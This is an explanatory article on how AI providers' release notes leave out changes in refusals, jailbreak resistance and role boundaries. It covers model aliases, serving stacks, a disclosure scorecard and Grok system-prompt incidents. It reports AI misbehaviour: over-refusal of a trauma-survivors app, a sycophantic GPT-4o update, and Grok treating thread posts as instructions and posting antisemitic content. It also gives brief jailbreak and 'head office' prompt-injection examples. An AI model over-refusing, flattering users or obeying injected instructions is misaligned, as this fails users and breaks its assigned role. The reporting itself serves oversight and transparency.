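# Release notes and unannounced changes in the safety behaviour of AI models

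## What release notes describe and what a deployed model consists of

A release note is a provider's short public statement of what changed in a model or product. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models (programs that generate text in reply to text) on their own servers, and they change the models and the surrounding software many times a year. Customers can inspect neither the models nor the software, so for most of them the note is the only account of a change. Notes tend to cover features, speed and price. They often leave out safety behaviour: what the model refuses, how easily a user can trick it into breaking its rules, and whether it keeps to its assigned role. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine providers and found that two flag safety-relevant changes in their notes.

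In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began refusing requests of a kind it had previously fulfilled for one developer's app, which used the model to turn trauma survivors' accounts into structured reports for police or therapists. On 6 May, Google had released a new version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and redirected the previous version's name, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to it. The release note mentioned improvements in code and function calling (the model's ability to trigger a developer's own software) but did not mention refusals.

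The story relies on the developer's own account in a forum post titled *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*. The developer blamed the 05-06 version but did not say which model name the app was calling. Another forum user connected the problem to the redirect.

### The documents and their readers

A changelog is a running list of release notes, and providers keep several for different readers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, and related tools. Anthropic publishes separate notes for its consumer apps and for Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI's *Changelog* is also for developers, while its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern ChatGPT.

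Developers read a changelog to find out what might break. For the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic listed the price, the amount of text the model can take in, and the request settings that now return an error. Refusals are covered instead in the system card, also called a model card, a longer document in which a provider reports safety tests of a model. Regulators, researchers and companies that build on the model treat these cards as evidence of how it behaves. But a card describes the model as it was at launch, and a later change to the same product may get no more than a release note.

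OpenAI's notes also list revisions of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On 18 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced clearer guidance on how an assistant should handle false premises. This changed the intended behaviour, but the entry does not list a model version that follows the new guidance or a date from which one will.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that should never point to anything else. Developers who have tested their product against a model request the snapshot by name so that the model doesn't change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recommends a different name for products in regular service. A family name such as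 "GPT-5" is even less specific, since it covers a whole product line.

The form of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, and `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, as a snapshot. Google sorts its names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, but says only that stable models "usually don't change".

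The Gemini redirect angered developers because they had taken the date in the name as a promise that the model would not change. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer called the 03-25 model and posted the server's response, which listed 05-06 as the model version. Others in the thread replied that a preview model never carried any guarantee. That is a fair reading of "preview", but the date in the name then serves no purpose. On 26 June 2025, Google redirected the same name to a third model, the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`.

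### One request through the serving stack

The serving stack is everything between a user's request and the reply. If someone asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the question passes through roughly the parts below. Providers arrange these parts differently, so the order is only illustrative, but a change to any part can change the reply.

1. The surface is the chat app or the API through which the question arrives. A chat app may add material of its own, such as remembered facts about the user or a chosen tone.
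2. The router decides which model gets the question. The server looks up the model name, follows it if it is an alias, and may then choose among several models. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that picked out conversations with signs of acute distress and sent them to a particular model. Usage limits matter too: from March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.
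3. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider or the developer places ahead of the user's message. OpenAI used a system prompt update in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
4. Input classifiers are separate programs, usually small models, that score the question for danger and can block it before the main model reads it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models; as Abraham and Bucknall point out, OpenAI's own API does not have that filter.
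5. Retrieval and tools add text from outside, such as search results or a company's documents, to what the model reads.
6. The tokenizer cuts all this text into short pieces called tokens, and the model weights, the numbers that training has set, turn them into a probability for every possible next token. A provider can alter the weights by further training. It can also swap in a smaller model that it has trained to imitate the larger one (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization).
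7. Inference settings and software determine how long a reasoning model works before it answers and how the system picks each token from the probabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that changes at this point had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers, with the weights unchanged.
8. Output classifiers check the reply and can cut it off or put a standard refusal in its place.

A refusal may come from a classifier that checks the model's input or output, from an instruction in the system prompt, or from the weights, and the user may not be able to tell which. The developer of the trauma app reported refusals with every filter switched off. This suggests that the weights caused them, although a filter that customers cannot switch off could also have done so.

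A snapshot fixes much less than this list. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model identifier. On the same page, it says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks tokens) are infrastructure that can change while the identifier stays the same. It tells customers to expect "minor differences in observable behavior" from time to time, but gives no figure for "minor". A slightly stricter classifier would leave most conversations untouched, but it could lead to refusals for a whole class of borderline questions that were previously answered, and those might be the only questions a particular customer asks.

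### Refusals, jailbreaks and role boundaries

A model's refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that it declines. Some refusals are correct, but declining a legitimate request is over-refusal. For example, an overcautious model may decline a question about cleaning products because it resembles a request for a toxic gas recipe. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) instead measures the response rate, which is how often a service directly answers. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also return empty boilerplate or a partial answer. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. Anyone counting refusals then has to decide how to classify partial answers.

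A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model produces content its rules prohibit. For example, a children's reading tutor that must never swear might refuse to list swear words but use them when asked to write an angry pirate's lines for a school play. The attack success rate is the share of such attempts that obtain the prohibited content. The refusal rate is a poor guide to the attack success rate, since a model can refuse every plain request and still comply with a disguised one.

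Role boundaries are the limits that a model's assigned role places on whose instructions it obeys, what expertise it claims and what it says it is. A supermarket's recipe assistant crosses one if it starts giving tax advice because a user typed "head office has new instructions for you". Providers rank the sources of instructions to prevent this. Since September 2025, the order in OpenAI's Model Spec has been, from highest to lowest, root (rules that nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline. The developer's instructions to the recipe assistant therefore outrank the user's, whatever the user claims about head office. An update that made the model more obliging towards users could make it follow this ranking less reliably without changing what it refuses.

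### Ways a note can fail

Developers sometimes change a model without publishing a note, or publish one only later. OpenAI lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* did not mention this until 4 February, so anyone comparing the model's answers between those dates had no entry to check them against. The 4 February entry also announced a correction to an unintended part of the reduction.

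More often, a note exists but omits the safety change. The Gemini note of 6 May is an example, if the developer's account is right. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced the same update on Google's developer blog, described the gains in coding, and told customers of the previous version that "no action is required". He added that Google had updated the model card, and a change missing from a note may still be documented elsewhere. But a customer who reads that no action is required has little reason to open the card.

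A note can also be too vague to test. On 12 August 2024, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o with the words "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not describe in detail how the responses differed. Such differences are hard to measure, but the entry still gives outsiders no statement to check. The entry of 5 November 2024 for GPT-4o mini has even less detail, recording only that there was an update and which users received it.

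Companies sometimes describe a change in one set of release notes but not in another. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5.2 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, would now be "more measured and grounded in tone". In the developer changelog entry for the same day, it wrote only that `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` now pointed to the latest model in ChatGPT. Developers who followed only the changelog learned that the model had changed, but not how.

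The last failure is the opposite one, in which the provider claims a change that measurement does not find. On 3 March 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. An outsider can check such a claim with a test battery, a fixed set of prompts rerun on each version or date, by putting the same legitimate questions to the old and new models and counting the dead ends. If the counts match, the note's claim about dead ends fails, at least for the kinds of question in the battery.

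### Change under one name, change between versions, and noise

When a customer keeps calling the same model name and the behaviour changes, either the provider has pointed the name to different weights or some other part of the serving stack has changed. The customer has changed nothing and may have no reason to run tests.

A change between named versions reaches customers who decide to move, say from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. They know the model is new and can test it before they switch, but they may not have a description of how its refusals differ from the old model's. The same update can reach some customers as a new version and others under a name they already use. Customers who chose the 05-06 version of Gemini got the change by switching versions, while those who kept calling 03-25 got it under the old name.

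Abraham and Bucknall call a change in a deployed system a silent update if the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and an effective date. The Gemini redirect was not silent by this definition, because Google's entry of 6 May gives both version names and the date. Developers on Google's forum did call it silent, and they had received no warning. The entry did not mention any effect on refusals.

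The remaining possibility is noise, meaning that nothing has changed and the two replies differ by chance. A model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a borderline question can get an answer in one run and a refusal in the next. Suppose a model refuses a certain question one time in five. Someone who asks it once on each of two dates has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of seeing an answer and then a refusal, even if the model and stack are unchanged. Chance would not plausibly explain twenty refusals in twenty independent attempts, because the probability of that result from the same model is 0.2²⁰, which is effectively zero. Chance is also a poor explanation for what the trauma app's developer described, which was refusals across many users.

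Testers can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how far the system strays from the most probable token. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1 to do this. The setting is not always available. Anthropic removed it from the message functions of its Python library in version 1.0, of August 2026. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. Abraham and Bucknall stress that both controls act on sampling within a fixed snapshot. Neither guarantees that the same snapshot is still in use on the second test date, so a tester who sets the temperature to 0 in March and again in June may still be comparing two different models.

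## How providers write release notes and what they leave out

A provider already has test results for a new model when it writes the release note. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests, and was published after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. Staff test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one candidate model, which they check before release. They run it on fixed datasets that cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, deal mostly with users trying to do harm but also cover questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test and looks at their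 ratings and usage.

OpenAI's release note for the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 gave users little information about changes in the model's behaviour. OpenAI listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in technical subjects and "subtle changes to the way it responds". It did not mention that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI could have included these doubts, but it had no measurement of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to report because its launch tests did not cover it. A week later OpenAI admitted that its release notes "didn't have enough information about the changes we'd made".

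### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to compare practice across the industry. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which are services such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI that run models from several developers.

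The scorecard has 29 questions for the nine providers, about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and the models on offer. Most are yes-or-no questions worth one point, and the maximum score is 37. One rater scored all the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, an access date and a supporting passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not rescore the providers. The paper therefore has no measure of how often two raters would agree, which matters most for questions that require judgement, such as whether a changelog discloses "safety-relevant changes".

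The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more informative about release notes than the totals.

| Practice | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Describes behaviour changes in them, not only launches | 3 or 4 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in them | 2 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
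| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

The figure in the second row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give two counts in the same sentence, "four of nine" in words and "3/9" in the scoring code. On either count, fewer than half the providers tell customers how an existing model's behaviour changed.

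Six providers compare the safety of successive versions somewhere in their public documents, but only two flag safety changes in their changelogs. Most of these companies evidently have some safety information about new versions but publish it outside the changelog. The yes-or-no scoring probably also makes the changelogs look more thorough than they are, since one that occasionally mentions refusals can score the same as one that covers every change.

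People who use a chatbot get even less information about versions than developers do. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence and does not show misconduct. A company may keep careful internal records of every change and still score zero on a question if it publishes none of them.

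### The GPT-5 card and the missing snapshot

GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample, and Abraham and Bucknall use it to show what outsiders still cannot check. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety scores by category. Each score, which OpenAI calls `not_unsafe`, is the share of replies that do not break the relevant policy.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one of those scores still holds. The card lists the scores under the family names `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The auditor can call a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, through the API, but the card does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. If she runs comparable tests and gets a worse score, the model may have changed since the evaluation, or she may be testing a different version from the one OpenAI tested.

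Naming the snapshot in the system card would remove part of this ambiguity. The API returns a model name, but the provider sets it, and outsiders can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those the provider evaluated. Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap, writing in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some figures for dangerous capabilities in that card are the highest found across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model customers use.

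The technical problems look solvable. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the files have not changed.

Terms of service can also discourage this kind of checking. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five, including OpenAI, prohibit using the service to build competing products, and a provider could plausibly apply that clause to benchmarking. An academic who measures refusals is not obviously building a competing product, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against the research.

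OpenAI has since become somewhat more specific. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) ties its evaluations to "the version shipped on 2/26/2026", but developers cannot call a model by that date. They reached the model through an alias, `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, which OpenAI introduced on 3 March and redirected to a newer version on 16 March. The card therefore described the model behind that alias for at most 13 days.

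### What the notes claim

OpenAI's release note of 10 February 2026 for GPT-5.2 Instant is typical of how the company announces a small update. It says the update "improves response style and quality", with a more measured tone and clearer answers to requests for advice, "more reliably placing the most important info upfront". A tester could check the last claim by asking both versions the same practical questions and noting where the main point appears. None of the claims is about safety. Someone who asks how to come off a sleeping pill could get a calmer answer, a more cautious one or a refusal, and all three might count as "measured". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the update "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). That may well be true of typical conversations, but it gives no information about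 borderline ones.

OpenAI's release note of 3 October 2025 includes a safety claim, that GPT-5 Instant now "performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" in conversations with signs of acute distress. An outsider could test this by giving both models the same conversations and having clinicians grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. But OpenAI did not name a dataset, a measure or a margin in the note, so a tester who found a small difference could not tell whether it contradicted the claim.

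A third entry, from 6 June 2025, is unusual because it gives a safety reason for a change. OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model, deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of replies, because automated monitoring had detected "an increase in content flags". The entry gives no figure for the increase and does not identify the kinds of content involved. The notes have no earlier entry for the deployment, so their readers first learned of the version when OpenAI removed it. A change meant to affect only length seems to have affected something that OpenAI's safety systems track, and the company found out from live traffic.

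Some of OpenAI's notes are more practical than these. On 25 September 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, OpenAI advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In the entry for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it warned that a monitoring system could stop a conversation for review, which is safety behaviour that developers can plan for. But the entries for updates to `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October record only that the alias has moved, without describing how the new version behaves.

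### Why the notes are thin

The best-documented reason for gaps in release notes is that providers do not fully know what has changed. In an August 2024 comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Ted Sanders of OpenAI described training as "more discovery than invention" and wrote that staff often don't know exactly what will come out. He added that the company had long wanted to describe each model's differences but did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story". OpenAI gave a similar reason for its vague GPT-4o note that month, writing that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem.

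This is a good reason not to promise a complete list of changes, since tests cover only some of the endless variety of requests a model can respond to. It is a weaker reason for leaving out results the provider has. Sanders's worry about false confidence also applies to a note that lists only improvements, because if the note doesn't mention refusals, readers may assume they stayed the same.

Release notes are also written for a particular audience. In the entry for GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the update was about "the parts of the ChatGPT experience people feel every day", and listed tone, relevance and conversational flow. It is reasonable to infer that this focus on everyday users explains the missing safety information, since few of them want a table of policy violations. However, refusals are an everyday matter for some users, such as a crime novelist whose murder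 scenes the model declines to write.

OpenAI's decisions about what to announce also depend on which changes it considers small. It later explained that it did not proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle". It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and the size of a change to training is indeed a poor guide to the size of its effects.

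Providers may also leave out detail because it could help attackers. If a provider announced that its new model was worse at resisting requests for violent content, people who wanted such content would know to try that model. This explanation is an inference, as OpenAI did not offer it in any of the statements above. It is somewhat plausible for notes that describe a specific weakness, such as wording that gets past a filter, but much less so for scores by category, which do not contain a working jailbreak and which several providers already publish in their system cards.

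Providers may also leave out unfavourable changes because admitting them could hurt business, though this is an inference. After OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3 Instant card that the model had become worse in some safety categories, the technology news site VentureBeat covered the decline under a separate subheading in an article about the launch. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter disclosure rules because of the cost of compliance, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. These incentives are plausible, but they do not establish why anyone left a particular sentence out of a particular note. OpenAI did publish the unfavourable results, so the risk of bad publicity evidently did not deter it, at least in a less widely read document.

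### Whether system cards fill the gap

Providers can reasonably reply to complaints about thin release notes that the safety information is in the system card. Notes have to be short, but a card can run to more than two hundred pages, as Anthropic's does for Claude Opus 4.7, and explain how the provider ran each test. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusal rates and safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro, which is the comparison a customer needs before switching.

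The launch of GPT-5.3 Instant bears the reply out in one respect. In the release note of 3 March 2026, OpenAI announced fewer dead ends and caveats and did not mention any loss of safety. In the card, dated a day earlier, OpenAI gave the share of acceptable replies for three successive models on a set of difficult conversations:

| Content category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
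|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 |
| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The share of prohibited replies for sexual content rose from 7.4% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 13.4% with GPT-5.3 Instant, while the share for non-violent illicit behaviour fell from 16.8% to 7.9%. An outsider could use either result to build a comparable test.

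OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so these are not the rates that ordinary users would see. It considers the declines for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour to have low statistical significance. It also found no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tested the model with live users. OpenAI had explained in its documentation for GPT-5.1 that its offline tests use long conversations close to a "worst case", while online measurements show how common a problem is in real use, so the two findings on self-harm can both be right.

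OpenAI wrote in the card that the new model performs, on average, above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant. However, the new model's plain average across the eight scores is 0.905, slightly below both GPT-5.1 Instant (0.909) and GPT-5.2 Instant (0.916), so OpenAI presumably weighted the categories or included other tests. For sexual content, OpenAI mentioned additional safeguards in ChatGPT but none for the API, where developers could call the same model from 3 March.

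In this case, a diligent reader could find the information. The reply is wrong more often for the smaller updates between launches. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", but it did not say what counts as "big".

OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, and the release note does not mention a safety test or refer to a card. Scores for the updated model appeared on 2 March in the GPT-5.3 Instant card, because OpenAI used the latest versions of its older models as the comparison. They are in the middle column of the table above. By then OpenAI was replacing the model, and the card does not separate the effect of the February update from ordinary variation between test runs. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and described the change as an improvement in "follow-up tone" with fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe".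 The card, which contains evaluations of the February version, does not cover this update.

Some smaller updates do get a safety document. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the October 2025 update on distress and reports a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses. It appeared on 27 October, 24 days after the update, and until then customers had the claim of improvement without the figures. In August 2026 OpenAI issued a system card for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It used the month of release to distinguish them from the July versions, which remained in use in some products.

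The practice had become more common by that autumn. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna. The developer changelog has no entry for 29 October, perhaps because the update did not affect the API. A developer who wants to follow changes in safety behaviour therefore has to check both the cards and the changelog. Abraham and Bucknall propose that fixed triggers, rather than the provider's discretion, should determine when a provider discloses a change.

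Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated list of revisions in the card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September 2026, it added a note that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. Anyone who copied the original scores can see from the list that those scores are out of date.

OpenAI also publishes safety figures on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page launched in May 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying that system cards describe safety "at launch", while the hub lets it share results on an ongoing basis. Continued reporting is the right aim, but to show what a particular update did, the hub would need dated figures for the versions before and after it.

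The simplest remedy would be to add a sentence about known drawbacks to the note itself. In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to include "an explanation of known limitations" when it announces incremental updates to ChatGPT. It did so on 7 June 2025, when it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice feature could slightly reduce audio quality. But none of the five notes it published on its Instant models between January and May 2026 lists a known limitation of the model. One of the five is the 3 March note for GPT-5.3 Instant, published the day after OpenAI reported that the model's performance had declined on sexual content and self-harm.

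## How behaviour changes while the model name stays the same

A provider can change what a model refuses, or how well it keeps to its role, without changing the name customers use. Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, while system-layer changes alter other parts of the serving stack, such as the system prompt or classifiers. At the surface layer, a chat app can behave differently from an API or swap models mid-conversation. Abraham and Bucknall observe that AI rules mostly deal with the model layer, although many changes happen above it. Snapshots also mostly fix the weights, so behaviour can still change through the other layers.

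### Aliases and redirected names

The Chinese company DeepSeek offered its general model to developers under the name `deepseek-chat`. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives the dates and includes an eleventh release, from April 2026.

| Date | Version behind `deepseek-chat` | Days until replaced | Improvements listed in the changelog |
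|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 | Following instructions, JSON output |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 | Coding, mathematics, reasoning, role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 | Writing, following instructions, coding |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 | Mathematics, coding, writing, file upload |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 | None |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 | Reasoning, web design, Chinese writing, search |
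| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 | Speed, tool use |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 | Fewer mixed-language replies, agent tasks |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 | None |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 | None |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 91 (planned) | None |

A developer who called `deepseek-chat` throughout this period used eleven versions without changing their code. If a company had needed ten days to test its product against V3.1-Terminus, DeepSeek would have replaced that version before the testing was finished.

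DeepSeek tied each of these updates to a named version and a date, so none was silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But DeepSeek did not mention refusals or jailbreaks in any of the entries. Two entries do bear on role boundaries. In May 2024 DeepSeek wrote that the model had become better at following the system prompt, where a developer sets the assistant's role. In June 2024 it wrote that the model had become much better at playing different characters on request. That could help an assistant stay in its assigned role, but could also help a user who asks it to play a character that ignores the rules. DeepSeek gave no figures for either effect.

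DeepSeek had safety results for at least one of the updates. When it moved `deepseek-chat` to V2.5 in September 2024, it listed six benchmark scores in the changelog, all for general ability or coding. In a launch post on the same day, DeepSeek (2024) reported that the model's overall safety score on an internal test had risen from 74.4% to 82.6%. Its "safety spillover rate", a measure of how far safety measures affect normal queries, had fallen from 11.3% to 4.6%. DeepSeek did not explain how it calculated this rate. If it is close to a rate of over-refusal, the share of ordinary questions that the model wrongly declined fell by more than half, and customers who read only the changelog would not have known. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to hide these favourable results. More likely, it didn't think developers would look for information about refusals in a changelog.

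A snapshot protects a customer from this kind of change if the provider offers one and keeps it fixed. Five of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored describe a snapshot identifier in their product documentation, and two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. Google redirected the dated Gemini 2.5 Pro previews in 2025, so a date in a model's name does not guarantee that the model behind it stays the same.

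DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* describes a separate web address where the name `deepseek-chat` still referred to V3.1-Terminus until 15 October 2025, sixteen days after DeepSeek replaced that version. Until then, developers could send the same questions to both versions and compare the refusals.

DeepSeek planned to retire `deepseek-chat` in July 2026, but it has also changed the models behind names that look more specific. On 31 July 2026 it put a new version behind `deepseek-v4-flash`. The architecture and size were the same, but DeepSeek had redone the post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses. DeepSeek listed nine benchmark scores for the new version, none of which measures refusals. On 10 September it retired that model and temporarily routed requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash.

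### System prompts

Editing a system prompt can change a model's replies immediately, without further training. Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI left the prompt visible. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin then confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it once people pointed it out. Outside reports had identified the cause before the company explained it, which is unusual for a change to a chatbot.

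In the next incident, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement quoted by Neowin (2025). Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI explained the cause on 16 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to set up a team to watch for such incidents around the clock.

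Grok had also produced replies questioning the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. Even after a company admits to an edit, outsiders may not know which strange replies it caused.

The July incident shows most clearly how a system prompt can weaken refusals. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI restored old instructions to Grok when it updated some of the software behind it. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. The company published an explanation on 11 July, which Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

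To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that instructed it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread instead of "refusing to respond to unsavory requests". This was also a failure of role boundaries, because posts that Grok was only supposed to reply to in effect served as instructions.

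The old instructions may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That edit came before the antisemitic posts and pushed Grok in the same direction as the old instructions, so both changes may have contributed. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but publication only helps if the published file contains everything the model receives. By xAI's own account, the harmful lines came from an update to code outside that file.

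xAI did announce its next edit. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from mid-July in which the company described two problems with its Grok 4 model. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. xAI wrote that it had "tweaked the prompts" and posted the details on GitHub. A reader could compare the old and new text line by line, which few release notes allow.

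The New York Times used the published prompts to test how much of Grok's behaviour depended on them. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had previously used. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" with the 16 May prompt, but answered with the 6 July prompt. The method recreates old behaviour only approximately, because the model behind the API may have changed since May. But it separates the effect of the prompt from that of the weights, and it suggests that changing the prompt alone can turn a refusal into an answer.

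Snapshots mostly protect developers from system prompt edits, because developers who call a model through the API normally write their own system prompt. People who use the provider's own chatbot get every edit. Some providers announce edits, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant. But xAI explained two of the three Grok incidents only after the replies had drawn public attention, and the third only after users had found the line in the system prompt.

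### Classifiers, routing and fallback

A provider can change which questions a model answers by adjusting a single number in a safety classifier. Suppose the classifier gives each question a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. A question about mixing cleaning products scores 0.7, so the model answers it. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.6, the same question is refused, although the weights and the snapshot name are unchanged. In its documentation, Anthropic treats classifiers as infrastructure that can change under a fixed model identifier, so choosing a snapshot does not prevent such changes.

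DeepSeek's changelog contains an unusually clear note about a classifier. On 13 November 2026, the company gave developers an optional safety check that reviews the model's input and output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. DeepSeek said safety was among the features already working alongside the model in its own app. A developer can therefore send the same question to the same model and get a refusal only when the check is on. DeepSeek advised anyone offering a service to the public to turn the check on, but did not publish how often the check blocks legitimate requests.

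Routing changes which model answers. When OpenAI's router detected signs of acute distress, it could switch the user to a model with different training within the same ChatGPT conversation. If replies about self-harm later became more cautious, an outsider could not easily tell whether OpenAI had changed the router, the model or both. Developers have the same difficulty, because none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses in its API responses how it routed a request.

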